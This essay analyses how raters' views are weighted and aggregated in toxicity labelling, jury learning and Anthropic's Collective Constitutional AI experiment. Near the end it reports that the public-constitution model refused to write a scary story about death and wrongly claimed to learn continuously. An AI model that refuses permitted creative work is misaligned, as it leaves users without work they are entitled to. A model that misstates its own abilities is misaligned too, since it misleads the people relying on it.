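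Extra weight can change labels quickly. In the earlier example, 30% of a group with three quarters of the raters and 80% of a group with one quarter called a comment toxic. Counting each vote from the smaller group twice produces an exact tie:

(0.75 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.80) / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.50

Any larger weight makes the label "toxic".

One objection to giving extra weight to raters from the targeted group is that equal citizens should have equal votes. If raters have authority because they represent the public, doubling some people's votes weakens the claim that the result is the public's decision. A defender can reply that democracies sometimes guarantee small minorities more influence than their numbers would give them. Groups may also disagree about who the target is. Jews and Palestinians could each claim to be the target of the same post about Israel, and somebody would have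 to choose between them. Extra weight also magnifies individual mistakes, particularly if a group has only two or three raters on an item.

The argument from knowledge is persuasive on what a slur means or how it affects the people it names. It gives less support for giving those people extra votes on whether a site should remove the slur, because that decision also concerns free speech, on which they have no special expertise. Extra weight for their ratings also won't always make labels stricter, since Black raters in *ModelCitizens* gave content about Black people lower toxicity ratings than other raters did.

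### Judgments that rest on prejudice

Gordon and colleagues warn that a practitioner who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. This is a strong reason to exclude racist raters from the task of recognising contempt for Black people, because their beliefs make them unreliable at it. It doesn't justify excluding them from a survey of public opinion, because the results would then make the country look more tolerant than it is.

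Authority is the difficult case. Prejudiced citizens can still vote, and Coyne says that people with authority give others reasons to act because of who they are, regardless of what they say. A critic could answer that courts and rights limit what voters can do to a minority, whereas a majority of raters might directly decide what abuse members of that minority have to read. Coyne accepts that raters' discretion can be limited and that their verdict must be a reasonable view of what "harmful" means.

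A developer who excludes prejudiced raters also needs a test for prejudice. Suppose the developer removes the quarter of raters with the highest scores on a scale of racist beliefs. In Sap and colleagues' first study, these scores correlated with conservatism at 0.70. If both measures follow bell curves, about 87% of those removed would be more conservative than the typical rater. The remaining pool would lean further left on every question, including those unrelated to race. The test would also miss other prejudices, such as contempt for religious people.

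Seth Baum (2020) calls the question of whose views to include "standing", and argues that designers can't avoid deciding it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses the problem in terms of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, and concludes that voting procedures seem unable to settle it. Any vote on whose views to include would first require a decision about who can vote.

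Limiting which verdicts raters can give is usually better than limiting who can be a rater. A company can announce that racial contempt always counts as toxic and let a representative group decide the questions that the rule leaves open. Prejudiced people then keep their say on swearing or spam, but can't vote to make racist abuse acceptable. The company still imposes a value on people who reject it, but it uses a rule that they can read and criticise rather than screening them out with a hidden personality test.

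### Who picks the jury

Jury learning lets a practitioner decide how many seats each group gets on the jury. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views only moves the designers' moral choices elsewhere, often where they are hard to see. By this argument, a developer who once wrote the rule against insults now makes a moral choice by allocating the jury's seats.

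A dishonest moderator can use the search for a counterfactual jury to find the least noticeable change in seats that gives the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners could exclude a relevant group on purpose, and that platforms could use juries to avoid blame. A platform also decides which comments go to a jury and whether the verdict is binding.

They defend the method by pointing out that a standard classifier also has a jury, made up of whoever happened to label its data, and that nobody chose it deliberately. They want companies to publish each jury's composition and let outsiders try other juries on the same comments. They compare the resulting complaints to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side has removed jurors for reasons the law forbids.

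Critics can contest what is published, but publication doesn't give them the power to change it. Coyne classes jury learning under authority, for which his conditions are representative selection and a company that has agreed to follow the result. A jury that one practitioner picks freely doesn't meet these conditions. It would come closer if a random draw or a body outside the company chose the jury's composition, and if the company fixed that composition before seeing any verdicts.

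### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to give the American public a say in a language model's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 adults helped to write them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it had no quota for race because the survey company's tools didn't allow one.

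The organisers admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted many confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement, so the sample probably overrepresented people interested in AI.

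Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could then add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants contributed 1,127. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands they considered irrelevant or technically impossible, leaving 275. The average participant voted on fewer than 40.

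A computer program then sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They took the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. In the raw data, the groups had 708 and 386 members. Here is how two imaginary statements would have fared with groups of that size:

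| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | Left out |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed at least 72% support in both groups, which is much stricter than a simple majority. The smaller group could therefore block a principle, though it couldn't add one that the larger group opposed. A minority spread across both groups had no such protection. If members of one religion made up 5% of each group and all of them objected while everyone else agreed, the product of the two groups' support rates would still be about 0.90. For privacy reasons, Huang and colleagues didn't compare votes by demographic group, so they can't show whether this happened.

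Most statements had broad support, with a median product of 0.70. The groups disagreed over whether the AI should put the common good before individual rights, and over the opposing statement that it should put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The method left both statements out of the constitution, so the model had no explicit rule on a question that divided people.

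Many of the principles that passed are too general to settle a dispute. One is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Others are to respect human autonomy and to avoid harming anyone, and each side of the abortion debate could cite one of these. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it. They also acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

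They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability.

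Human raters found little difference in helpfulness. The model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely statistically significant, although one of their tables labels the score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference.

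The public's constitution didn't make the model's opinions more like the public's. On OpinionQA, both models matched liberals slightly better than conservatives, but the public's model matched every political group two to three percentage points worse than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think the gap arose because the public's model more often gave no opinion. If so, it behaved as participants had asked, since they wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views.

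Some individual replies differed more. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained that it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public's model refused to tell a scary story about death, possibly because of a principle favouring the "least scary" response. People who voted for that principle may not have expected it to stop the chatbot from writing horror stories. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model wrongly claimed to learn continuously, an error that seems to come from the public's principle about learning from mistakes. The other model correctly answered that its training had fixed what it knew.

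The researchers chose these prompts to bring out differences, so the replies don't show how often the models diverged. Nobody measured how closely the model followed each principle, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also notes.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that a process can be democratic in name only, depending on how it turns people's input into rules. Participants in this one had real influence over the text, but the organisers chose the sample, removed statements and set the cutoff. Anthropic still used a constitution curated by employees for Claude, its commercial model. OpenAI kept more of the decision for itself when it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about the rules for its models. In Coyne's terms, it used their answers as evidence and kept the authority to decide. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed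 with OpenAI's existing document, and that the company made some changes where they didn't.
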